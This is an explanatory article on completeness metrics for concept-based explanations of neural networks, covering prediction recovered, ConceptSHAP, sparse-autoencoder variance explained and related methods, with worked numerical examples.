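# Completeness metrics: how much of a model's prediction a set of concepts explains

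## What does it mean for a set of concepts to explain a prediction completely?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of unlabelled numbers. Concept-based explanation methods look for patterns in these lists that a person could name, such as stripes, wheels or legal vocabulary, and use them to describe the network's behaviour. A completeness metric measures how much of the network such a description accounts for. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed one for image and text classifiers, and researchers who study language models now report related scores for far larger sets of concepts. These scores are not interchangeable, because a set of concepts may account for nearly all of one thing, such as the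 network's final answer, and much less of another.

### Activations, heads and concept scores

Choose one layer of the network and cut there. Everything up to and including that layer is the lower part, φ. Given an input x, it produces a vector of d numbers, the activation a = φ(x). Everything above the cut is the head, h, which turns the activation into the output, so that the whole network is

f(x) = h(a) = h(φ(x)).

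An image classifier may have one activation per image or one per patch. A language model has one for every token (a word or a fragment of a word), and its head takes the activations of all the tokens so far as input. The investigator chooses the layer, and a result at one layer may not hold at the next. Notation varies between papers. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses h for the lower part and g for the head.

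In most of this work, a concept is a direction in the d-dimensional space of activations, given by a unit vector c and meant to represent one property that a person would recognise. The concept score is how far the activation a extends in that direction, usually the inner product s = ⟨a, c⟩. If c represents "striped", photographs of zebras should have high scores and photographs of lakes low ones. Researchers usually assume that each concept is a single direction, although a network may not store properties this way, and some methods allow a concept to be a whole subspace.

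The oldest method described here starts from labelled examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, run both through φ, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept direction. Any two groups of images, even two random ones, will yield some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and reject concepts whose results are not consistent across runs.

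Labelling concepts is slow and finds only those that somebody thought to look for. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) finds concepts without concept labels. It cuts the images of one class into segments at three resolutions, so that it can capture textures, parts and whole objects. It then passes every segment through the network and clusters segments with similar activations. Each cluster is a candidate concept. Other methods find concepts by factorising a matrix. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that clustering and factorisation are versions of one problem. Both start with a matrix A, whose rows are the activations of n inputs, and look for a dictionary V of k directions and a matrix U of amounts such that A ≈ UVᵀ. K-means clustering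 lets each activation use exactly one direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be perpendicular, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers, so concepts can add up but never cancel.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

The same scheme covers the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which now dominates work on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap is tolerable only if few of the properties are present at once, so a dictionary that undoes superposition should have more entries than the activation has numbers and should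 use only a few entries at a time.

An SAE is a small network trained to do this. It encodes the activation into a list of scores, one for each entry (or latent) of the dictionary, and decodes the scores back into an approximate activation, the reconstruction â:

s = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Ds + b′

Here E and D are matrices, b and b′ are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The columns of D are the concept directions.

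Take an activation of two numbers, a = (4, 5), and a dictionary of three latents with directions c₁ = (1, 0), c₂ = (0, 1) and c₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Let the rows of E be the same three directions, and let b = (−4.5, −4.5, −1.4) and b′ = 0. The inner products of a with the directions are 4, 5 and 6.4. Adding b gives −0.5, 0.5 and 5.0, and ReLU turns the first of these into zero, so s = (0, 0.5, 5). Decoding then gives

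â = 0.5 × (0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4.5).

The unexplained residual, r = a − â, is (1, 0.5). Its squared length is 1.25, which is small compared with 41 for the activation. Whether the residual changes the prediction depends on the head. A head that outputs "yes" whenever the first number exceeds 3.5 would give different outputs for a and â.

Training adjusts the SAE's weights to make the squared length of r small on average, while a penalty pushes the scores towards zero. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents with a non-zero score on one token. In the example, two of the three latents are active, so the scores are not very sparse. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the Qwen3 language models with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and target L0 values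 of 80 and 160. At these settings, at most about one latent in a hundred is active on a typical token.

### Important concepts can still be insufficient

Suppose an investigator has ten concept directions and wants to know whether they explain why a network calls certain images zebras. Scoring each concept's importance separately is not enough. Kim and colleagues compute a concept's importance score by moving each zebra image's activation slightly in the concept's direction and taking the share of images for which the zebra output rises. The score doesn't depend on the size of the rise, so a concept that raised the output only slightly on every image would score a perfect 1. Ten such concepts could all score 1 while most of the evidence lay along an eleventh direction that nobody had found. Yeh and colleagues set out to address this problem, noting that ten concepts with high scores "may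 still be very insufficient" for understanding the predictions.

In their extreme example, the input is a row of independent fair coin tosses, each toss is a concept, and the network outputs 1 if the number of heads is odd and 0 if it is even. Knowing every toss determines the output, but if even one is unknown, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With ten tosses, knowing nine therefore doesn't help predict the output, even though it depends on all ten. A score based on small changes to the input may also miss these concepts altogether, because no toss pushes the output in a consistent direction.

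Importance scores can also be high for a concept the network doesn't use. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a network that uses only an animal's colour, in a collection where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The directions for "cat" and "white" will probably lie close together, so "cat" may look important even though the network doesn't use it.

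### Sufficiency and necessity

A set of concepts is complete if it is sufficient to recover the model's output. Whether the set is also necessary, meaning that the output fails without it, is a separate question. Ghorbani and colleagues define an important concept as a necessary one, and they tested both properties on 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes. When they gave the classifier only the segments that belonged to the five most important concepts, it came, in their words, "within 80% of the original accuracy". When they removed those segments instead, it misclassified more than 80% of the images it had got right. The two tests agree here, but they can disagree in other cases.

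Redundancy is the usual reason that sufficiency and necessity differ. If a head predicts "zebra" when it detects either stripes or a certain shape of muzzle, and zebra photographs always contain both, then each concept is sufficient and neither is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simplified model in which several carriers each hold enough information to flip the output. Restoring any one carrier flips the output, but deleting any one leaves it unchanged. The two effects depend on different quantities, and neither bounds the other without further assumptions. In the coin-toss example, by contrast, every concept is necessary and none is sufficient alone.

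Researchers test both properties by intervening on the network while it runs. Ablating a component means overwriting its activation with a value that holds no information about the current input, then letting the rest of the network run. The simplest value is zero, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for the component. Common alternatives are the component's mean over many inputs and its value on another input. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), these remove only the information that varies between inputs and leave whatever is constant. A related technique, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from a normal run into one with a corrupted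 input tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the normal one tests whether it was necessary.

A set of concepts can easily be sufficient if there is no limit on its size. If each of the d numbers in the activation counts as a concept, the concept scores are the activation itself, and the head can compute the same prediction from them. Adding a concept also never reduces completeness, as long as the predictor that reads the scores is free to ignore it. A completeness value is therefore not very informative unless we know how many concepts were used and, for an SAE, how many were active at a time.

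### Three things to be explained

The three main measures of completeness differ in what the concepts must account for. Prediction recovered measures how well one can predict the network's output from the concept scores alone, on a scale where chance is 0 and the original model is 1. Variance explained is the share of an activation's variation across many inputs that the reconstruction â captures. Loss recovered is based on the model's performance, and is the share of the damage from deleting an activation that one avoids by inserting its reconstruction instead.

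For a language model, performance normally means cross-entropy. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Cross-entropy is the average loss over a large body of text, and lower is better. Loss recovered compares three cross-entropies. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) measures them with the model unchanged, with the activations replaced by reconstructions, and with the activations set to zero.

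The second and third measures are different quantities, though papers on SAEs often report them side by side, as *Aligned Training* (2026) does. He and colleagues warn that variance explained reflects only the quality of the reconstruction at the activation and ignores the effects of the errors in later layers. Kůr and colleagues distinguish three errors. The reconstruction error is the distance between a and â, and the fidelity error is the distance between the outputs h(a) and h(â). The model completeness error is what remains when one replaces the head with the best available predictor of the output from the concept scores. This replacement affects how to interpret the error, because a predictor trained on the scores may exploit any correlation in the data. Ghorbani and colleagues found that players' jerseys, rather than the ball, were the most important concept for their classifier's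 "basketball" class, and 48 of the 50 training images they inspected contained a jersey. In such a collection, a score for jerseys would predict much of the output of a network that relied only on the ball.

### Completeness does not measure meaning

None of the three measures involves a person. Suppose that two directions, one for stripes and one for grass, suffice to recover an output. The blends "stripes plus grass" and "stripes minus grass" suffice equally well, because the original scores can be worked out from the new ones by addition and subtraction, but nobody would call either blend a concept. The sparsity constraint in an SAE gives some protection, since a photograph with stripes and no grass would need two active entries with the blends instead of one. But sparsity is only a proxy for meaning and does not guarantee it.

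The comparison by Fel and colleagues shows the same thing in real networks. On ResNet50, an image classifier, PCA had the lowest relative reconstruction error, at 0.54, compared with 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. The order was the same on two other classifiers. Yet they judge the NMF concepts particularly interpretable, based on worked examples and earlier studies with human subjects rather than on the figures in the comparison.

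Researchers therefore run separate tests of whether concepts mean anything. Ghorbani and colleagues asked about 30 people to pick the odd image out of six. They were right 99% of the time for the discovered concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. When participants had to name a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it. Cunningham and colleagues automated the test for SAE latents. A language model describes what activates a latent, then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on fresh text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Of the first five latents in one dictionary, the one described as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, although the reconstruction uses both in the same way.

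Yeh and colleagues suggest that when completeness is very high and the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be basing its decisions on other concepts that are hard to explain. That is possible, but the completeness score would be the same if the network used stripes and grass, as expected, and the concept search returned two directions that each blend them.

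## How much of the prediction can be recovered from the concept scores alone?

To measure how much of the prediction can be recovered, Yeh and colleagues discard the activation and keep only its concept scores. They fit a map that turns the scores back into an activation, pass the result through the model's original head, and measure the accuracy of its predictions. They then rescale this accuracy to get the completeness score.

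### From concept scores back to a prediction

Many networks process an image or a text in parts. VGG-16, an image classifier, has a convolutional layer that produces a 7 × 7 grid of activations with 512 numbers each, and each activation depends on one square of the image. For every part, Yeh and colleagues scale the activation to unit length and take its inner product with each of the m concept directions. They replace every value below a threshold β with zero, because a low inner product indicates only that the concept is absent. Then they divide the resulting vector of m values by its length. With β = 0.2, the inner products 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.6, 0 and 0.3, and dividing by the length then gives 0.89, 0 and 0.45.

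The scores of all T parts, placed end to end, form a list s of T × m numbers. Ten concepts in VGG-16 give 490 numbers, against 25,088 in the full activation. The map g turns s into a list of the activation's size, and the head h, which stays exactly as it was, turns that into a prediction. The completeness score is

η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance).

A_model is the original network's accuracy, A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_concepts is the accuracy of h(g(s)) with the best possible g. In the experiments, g is a two-layer neural network with 500 hidden units. The trained g may be worse than the best possible one, so a low score can result from poor training as well as from missing concepts.

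With a single concept, the division turns every value that passes the threshold into 1, so g receives the places where the concept occurs but not its strength. Yeh and colleagues leave out both steps in their 2022 restatement, so two papers that report this completeness score may have computed different things.

### One missing concept can remove everything

The coin-toss example shows how abruptly the score can change. The network there outputs 1 for an odd number of heads, an operation known as exclusive or (XOR), and the layer under study is the input itself. While any one toss is missing from the concepts, no g can do better than an accuracy of one half, and

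η = (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.

Once the last toss is included, g can pass the concept scores on unchanged, the head computes their XOR, and η is 1. An investigator who adds concepts one at a time would see η stay at 0 until the last one is added, so a low η doesn't show that the concepts found so far are irrelevant.

To divide a total score among its concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing what a group of players has earned together. They call the result ConceptSHAP. For concept i it is

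ψᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S with i) − η(S) ],

where S runs over all sets of the other concepts. Equivalently, one adds the concepts in every possible order and averages the rise in η at the moment when concept i joins. In the XOR example only the last concept to join produces a rise, each concept is last in one order out of m, and so each receives 1/m.

Shapley values are the only division that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total completeness score. Symmetry gives interchangeable concepts equal shares, and the dummy axiom gives nothing to a concept that never changes the score. Additivity requires that if a score is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares. The resulting shares don't show how concepts combine. If the output is the XOR of two coin tosses, each toss receives half the score.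 Two redundant concepts, either of which recovers the output alone, also receive half each, because whichever is added first produces the whole rise in the score.

### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts by training the concept directions and g together to predict the labels. Two more terms in the training objective keep each direction close to the image patches or phrases that resemble it most and keep the directions apart from one another. The search therefore optimizes completeness, which is also used to evaluate the concepts it finds.

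Yeh and colleagues first tested the search on artificial images with a known answer. Each of 15 shapes appears in an image with probability one half, in a random colour and position. The network predicts 15 yes-or-no labels that depend only on the first five shapes. For example, one label is the XOR of the second and third. Twenty graduate students then saw the ten patches nearest to each discovered direction and picked the shape they had in common. Each student judged two of five methods, so eight students judged each method. The students identified all five relevant shapes with Yeh and colleagues' method. They identified an average of 3.9 with PCA, 3.75 with k-means, 3.0 with the clustering method of Ghorbani and colleagues, and 2.75 with a version of that method that uses irregular image segments.

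For the last of these, the students agreed with the majority answer on 4.75 of the five concepts, although only 2.75 were correct. So the concepts looked coherent, but some repeated a shape already found or showed one that the labels didn't depend on. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that completeness adds information that coherence alone doesn't provide.

The second experiment used Inception-V3, which classifies the photographs in Animals with Attributes into 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy. The search used 26,905 images for training and 2,965 for evaluation. It produced 70 concepts, and 53 remained after removing one of each pair whose inner product exceeded 0.95. Many were relevant to several classes. For example, one that looked like grass mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Completeness stayed above 0.9 over a tenfold range of weights for the two extra terms.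 Chance accuracy with 50 classes is 2%, so a completeness of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of about 81% from the concept scores.

For the third, Yeh and colleagues took a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, again with 90% accuracy, and found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. If chance is 50%, the concept scores alone give 88.8% accuracy. Phrases near the first concept often contain "worst" and "awful", and phrases near the fourth often contain "excellent" and "perfectly". Appending five phrases near the first concept to every test review lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, and appending phrases near the fourth raised it to 0.678. These shifts are evidence that the network responds to such phrases, and they don't depend on g.

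The second concept, which covers milder criticism, lowered the average only to 0.364, but its ConceptSHAP value is higher than the first concept's (0.306 against 0.280). ConceptSHAP measures a concept's share of completeness, which is different from how much the concept can change predictions. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps with weakly negative reviews that the first misses.

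The four published ConceptSHAP values are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. They sum to 0.901, but the efficiency axiom requires 0.97, and rounding can account for less than 0.01 of the gap. Yeh and colleagues don't explain the gap in their appendix, but they do say there that they estimated the values with KernelSHAP, which fits a regression instead of evaluating every set of concepts. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, note that approximations to Shapley values may slightly break their properties. An approximation is unavoidable with 53 concepts, which form about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets, but not with four, which form only 16.

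Another possible cause is the score of the empty set. Li and colleagues subtract that score from the total when they state efficiency, and the IMDB values would add up if it were about 0.07. For the score to be that high, giving every review the same answer would have to be right about 53% of the time. The paper does not show which explanation is correct.

### Right answers or the model's answers

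The score measures agreement with the true label y, not the network's prediction. A map g trained on labels may correct some of the network's mistakes, so η can exceed 1. If a two-class network is right 90% of the time and g reaches 92% from the concept scores, η is (0.92 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 1.05. Something similar happens when researchers train a concept-based classifier to replace an opaque one. *AnyBottle* (2026) compares such classifiers with their teacher networks on six datasets and reports that the classifiers match or exceed the networks' accuracy.

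The completeness score η can also be 1 when the reconstructed prediction and the original network disagree on some inputs. Suppose each is right on 90% of inputs, but they never make mistakes on the same input. With two classes, they disagree on 20% of inputs, and η is 1.

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, remove the problem by replacing the label with the model's own output. If one wants to know how an applicant's profession affects a lending model, they argue, it doesn't matter whether the applicant later repaid the loan. They then derive a closed form for the simplest case, in which the model's output h and a single concept c are both either +1 or −1. The best accuracy with which anyone can guess the output from the concept is

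S = ½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[h | c = ℓ]| × P(c = ℓ),

with ℓ equal to +1 and −1.

Take 1,000 photographs, of which 300 show stripes. A model outputs "zebra" for 80% of the striped photographs and 10% of the others. The average output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 with stripes and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 without, so

S = ½ + ½ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.87.

Counting gives the same answer. Guessing "zebra" when there are stripes is right 240 times and guessing "not zebra" otherwise is right 630 times, for a total of 870 out of 1,000. Because the formula uses absolute values, the absence of a concept counts as much as its presence. No map has to be trained, but the result covers only one binary concept and a binary output.

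Random guessing is too low a zero point whenever classes are unequal in size, as they are in this example. With chance at one half, the rescaled score is (0.87 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.74. But the model outputs "zebra" for only 310 photographs, so always guessing "not zebra" would be right 69% of the time and score 0.38 without using the stripes at all. With that baseline as the zero point, stripes recover (0.87 − 0.69)/(1 − 0.69) = 0.58 of the prediction.

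Feng and colleagues relate their formula to the distinction between sufficiency and necessity. The completeness score concerns sufficiency because it depends on what the model outputs when the concept is present or absent. The importance score of Kim and colleagues concerns necessity because, under some assumptions about the last layer, it approximates how strongly the concept is present when the model outputs the class. In the example, 240 of the 310 "zebra" outputs, or 77%, are for striped photographs.

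### How much of the work does the fitted map do?

Yeh and colleagues send the reconstructed activation through the original head, instead of training a new classifier on the scores, because training g alone takes less compute and because the result is meant to reflect the architecture and parameters of the network under study. The definition undermines the second reason if g may be any function and each class has at least one activation that the head assigns to it. In that case, g can map the concept scores to a class in any way and output a stored activation for that class, and the head will return the same class. A_concepts is then the best accuracy with which anything could predict the label from the concept scores, and the head has no effect on it.

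Keeping the head therefore helps only if g is limited. Yeh and colleagues mention a linear map as an alternative to the small neural network, but with a linear g the head still makes no difference at the last layer. The head there multiplies the activation by a matrix of class weights, and if the classes' weight vectors are linearly independent, a linear g can be chosen to make the result match any linear classifier on the concept scores. Lower in the network, where the head is non-linear, a linear g is a real constraint.

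The number of scores also matters, because g receives m of them for every part of the input. A review of 200 words contains 191 overlapping ten-word passages, so four concepts could give g 764 numbers from which to reproduce a choice between two classes. *CEBaB* (2022), a study of language models that classify restaurant reviews, computes completeness for four concepts named by people (ambiance, food, service and noise). It uses the same kind of map, with 500 hidden units, and finds a completeness above 0.9 for every model. The concepts have clear meanings, but that result alone doesn't show how much of the prediction four arbitrary directions would have recovered.

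### Random directions as a control

If the activation has d numbers, any d linearly independent directions preserve all of it. Take the activation (4, 5) and the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), which mean nothing in particular. The inner products are 6.2 and 1.6, and

6.2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (4, 5).

A map g that computes this sum gives the head the exact activation. The threshold removes negative inner products, but when β = 0, as it is for the animal photographs, adding the opposite of every direction recovers them. Far fewer than d directions are often enough, because a trained classifier's activations already separate its classes and most of their variation may lie along a few directions.

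Several groups have run the corresponding control on concept bottleneck models, which are networks that predict from concept scores alone. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) replaced meaningful concepts with random hyperplanes, each of which labels an input by which side it falls on. One model learned to predict these labels, and a second learned the task from those predictions. As the number of hyperplanes grew, most of the information in the input passed through them. Graded scores always worked better than yes-or-no scores, but even yes-or-no scores carried more information than intended.

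*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) comes closest to Yeh and colleagues' setting because its models read their concepts from the activations of an existing network. With enough random directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. With equal numbers of each, learned concepts were only marginally better than random ones. Neither experiment computes the completeness score, since both replace the head with a newly trained predictor. But the head makes little difference when g is flexible, so the completeness score would likely show the same result. Yeh and colleagues compare their concepts with those from other discovery methods and from a version trained without the completeness term, but not with random directions.

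Information can leak through the annotation procedure as well as through the number of concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) kept the number fixed and replaced the concept names in a bird classifier with random phrases such as "bird pizza". In its examples, the classifier still predicted correctly from just one or two of these concepts. This happened because the annotation procedure checked for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to it, so the concept's label revealed the class.

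A set of concepts can also be complete without explaining anything. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) constructs a "perfect" explanation to test faithfulness measures. It has one concept per class, equal to that class's weight vector in the final layer. The projections onto these vectors determine the network's output, so prediction recovered is 1. But the concept for "zebra" is then just the weighted sum of features that the last layer uses to decide whether an image shows a zebra. The paper also uses randomly drawn vectors as the opposite test case, which a good measure should rate low.

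One answer to these objections is to weigh accuracy against the number of concepts used. *AnyBottle* plots the accuracy gap to the original network against the number of concepts and finds diminishing returns as concepts are added. A curve for random directions on the same axes would show how much the choice of concepts contributes. Another answer is to restrict which concepts each decision may use. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges concepts in a tree, with a separate small set at each branching point. With random concepts, the tree reached only 75% accuracy, less than an ordinary bottleneck with the same concept budget. The two were close when the budget was four times as large, so the restriction reduces leakage at small budgets but doesn't eliminate it.

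### Why completeness cannot pick out the right concepts

Even a high score from few concepts would not show that a search had found the network's own concepts. If we replace the scores s with Ms, where M is any invertible matrix, a new map that applies M⁻¹ and then g gives exactly the same predictions. Without the threshold and the normalisation, completeness is therefore the same for every such remixing of the scores, including the blends of stripes and grass.

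Choosing among the remixings requires a criterion other than completeness. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) shows that two classical methods, principal and independent component analysis, can provably recover known concepts if the concepts are independent and their distributions are not Gaussian. The second condition is needed because independent Gaussian variables of equal variance form a cloud that looks the same from every angle, so the data don't single out any set of axes. For dependent concepts, the paper proposes two methods that exploit the way images are composed, and these match the true concepts up to 29% better than competing methods.

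Yeh and colleagues' artificial shapes are favourable in this respect because an independent coin toss decides whether each one appears. Grass and rabbits do not appear independently in photographs, so the student study's perfect result is weaker evidence about the 53 animal concepts than it may seem, although the terms that keep each concept close to similar patches help select the concepts.

### Replacing the fitted map with an inverse

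*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) presents ICE, a method that factorises the activations a into concept scores and directions, then multiplies the two to obtain the reconstruction â, without training a map on labels. The head h takes â as input, and fidelity is the share of images for which h(â) and h(a) give the same class. A second version of fidelity divides the total absolute difference between the two outputs by the total absolute output of the original network. Both versions compare the explanation with the model rather than with the labels, so correcting the model's mistakes does not improve an explanation's score.

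Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet50 networks on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and on 200 species of bird, with 5 to 50 concepts for each class. PCA had the highest fidelity, NMF was close behind but fell further behind as the number of concepts rose, and k-means was worst. With 30 or more concepts, using the approximate model as a classifier lowered accuracy by 2–5% for PCA and NMF. The test of agreement was somewhat lenient because it considered only the top five classes for each prediction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of this kind will sometimes be incorrect.

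At the last layer before the output, ICE also separates the contribution of the concepts from the contribution of everything else. There the output for a class, before any conversion to a probability, is an inner product of the activation with the class's weight vector w, plus a constant b. Since a = â + r,

h(a) = ⟨â, w⟩ + ⟨r, w⟩ + b,

and the middle term is exactly what the unexplained residual adds to the output.

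### An exact sum of concept contributions

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, extend this sum to every concept separately. In MCD, a concept is a subspace that may have many dimensions. The method groups activations that lie near a common subspace and describes each group by its principal directions. The directions perpendicular to every concept form another subspace, the complement. Each activation then splits uniquely into a part for each concept and a part in the complement. The inner products of these parts with w, plus b, add up to the class output.

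The sum is exact for any set of concepts, good or bad, because the complement takes whatever is left. To measure how much the concepts cover, Vielhaben and colleagues split the weight vector instead of the activation. If w⊥ is the part of w that lies in the complement, their completeness score is

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|².

If w = (3, 4) and the only concept lies along (1, 0), then w⊥ = (0, 4) and η = 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. For the activation (4, 5), the concept contributes 12 to the output and the complement contributes 20.

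This score uses no labels, fitted map or test images, so extra capacity can't inflate it. But it also ignores how activations vary, so it can be too low or too high. If the second number were 5 for every input, the complement would always contribute 20 and the concept would determine the output perfectly, yet η would still be 0.36. With w = (10, 1), the same concept has an η of 0.99, but if the first number varies by 0.1 and the second by 10, the complement accounts for most of the changes in the output.

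On ten ImageNet classes and a retrained ResNet50, MCD needed 4.8 concepts on average to reach an η of 0.5, while PCA, with one direction per concept, needed 146.7. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that multi-dimensional concepts give more concise explanations. However, the MCD concepts have 44.2 dimensions on average, or roughly 212 in total, which is more than PCA uses. Counting concepts therefore favors methods with larger concepts. Still, a random subspace with 212 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions would contain about 10% of |w|² on average, so MCD's 50% is well above what the number of dimensions alone would explain.

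The value of η also depends heavily on how the network was trained. With five concepts, η was 0.89 for the standard ResNet50 and 0.49 for the retrained version, which has the same architecture and is slightly more accurate. Explanations with the same η can also differ greatly. Vielhaben and colleagues fixed η at 0.5 and erased concepts from the images one at a time. With PCA, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept, while MCD's subspaces spread the evidence across several concepts.

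HU-MCD, a 2025 successor, finds its concepts differently. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), which presents a rival method, HU-MCD takes image regions from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, and clusters their features. The resulting concepts are easy to name, such as "airplane tail" or "sky", but the method has difficulty with textures, colours and subtypes of an object. Vielhaben and colleagues had criticised Ghorbani and colleagues' method because its segments do not depend on the classifier and so may not match any division the classifier makes. The same concern applies to SAM's regions.

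### Training concepts to preserve the prediction

ICE finds its concepts by minimising reconstruction error and checks the predictions afterwards. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the predictions during the search by adding a penalty to NMF's reconstruction error. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the head's class probabilities for a and for â. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more.

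The evaluation used only images that the classifier gets right, so the label and the model's answer initially match. The comparison includes CRAFT, another method based on NMF, which factorises the activations of image crops. On the class "train", CRAFT's reconstructions gave 40% accuracy, compared with 100% for the original activations. The results below are for 25 concepts on ResNet-34, an image classifier, and lower is better throughout.

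| Method | ImageNet: error | ImageNet: KL | COCO: error | COCO: KL | CelebA: error | CelebA: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.148 | 0.212 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.498 | 0.110 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.375 | 0.021 |

On all three datasets, ICE reconstructs the activations best and FACE preserves the predictions best. FACE does so partly because it minimises the divergence directly. By a standard inequality, a divergence of 0.021 guarantees that the probability of any group of classes changes by at most about 0.10 on average. For the ImageNet divergence of 0.220, the bound is looser, at 0.33.

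A test that removes the most important concepts one after another gives more independent support. Higher scores mean accuracy falls more steeply, and on ImageNet FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE 0.484. But the penalty has to stay moderate, because results on this test fell sharply on ImageNet and COCO once λ exceeded about 1,000.

Changing the objective also changes which concept ranks as most important. For photographs of rabbits, it is the head in CRAFT and the fur on the body in FACE. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on features people would not expect, but they ran no study with human participants, and whether the extra penalty makes concepts harder to interpret remains untested.

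## How much of the activation do the concepts reconstruct?

The size of a reconstruction error means little by itself, because the numbers in an activation may run into the thousands at one layer and stay below one at another. Researchers therefore divide the error by that of the simplest possible reconstruction, which returns the mean activation ā for every input. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained,

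FVU = E‖a − â‖² / E‖a − ā‖²,

where E is the average over inputs and ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector. Variance explained is 1 − FVU. It is 1 when every reconstruction is exact, 0 when the reconstructions are no better than the mean, and negative when they are worse. The calculation needs neither labels nor the head.

High variance explained does not establish that the concepts are nearly complete, because most of the variance may lie in a direction that carries little information. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) reports on an SAE trained on the activations of a network that sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft. Variance explained was 0.9978 on test images. Sharma takes this to mean that the SAE preserves most of the information in the activations, but variance explained does not measure information.

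### Choices that change the score

Suppose four activations are (12, 1), (12, −1), (8, 1) and (8, −1). Their mean is (10, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 4 + 1 = 5 from it. If a dictionary reconstructs the first number of each exactly but always returns 0 for the second, every squared error is 1, so FVU is 1/5 and variance explained is 0.80.

If we forget to subtract the mean, the denominator becomes the average squared length of the activations, which is 105, and the score rises to 1 − 1/105 = 0.99. If we instead compute variance explained for each dimension separately and average the results, we get 1 for the first number, 0 for the second, and 0.50 overall. *Aligned Training* subtracts the mean and pools the dimensions, which gives 0.80 here, and the other SAE results below do the same unless noted. Pooling weights each dimension by its variance, so a dimension that varies little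 hardly affects the score.

The choice of tokens also affects variance explained. Adding a fifth activation, (110, 0), which the dictionary reconstructs exactly, moves the mean to (30, 0) and raises the sum of squared distances from the mean to 8,020. The squared errors still add up to 4, so variance explained rises from 0.80 to 0.9995, even though the reconstructions of the first four activations haven't changed.

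Language models often produce an outlier of this kind at the first position of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, evaluated one publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M, a small language model, on texts cut to different lengths. Variance explained was 97.6% for pieces of 128 tokens, 93.7% for 512 tokens and 88.1% for 2,049 tokens. Longer pieces contain proportionally fewer first positions, so outliers contribute less to the total. Dropping the first position from the 128-token pieces lowered the score to 96.0%.

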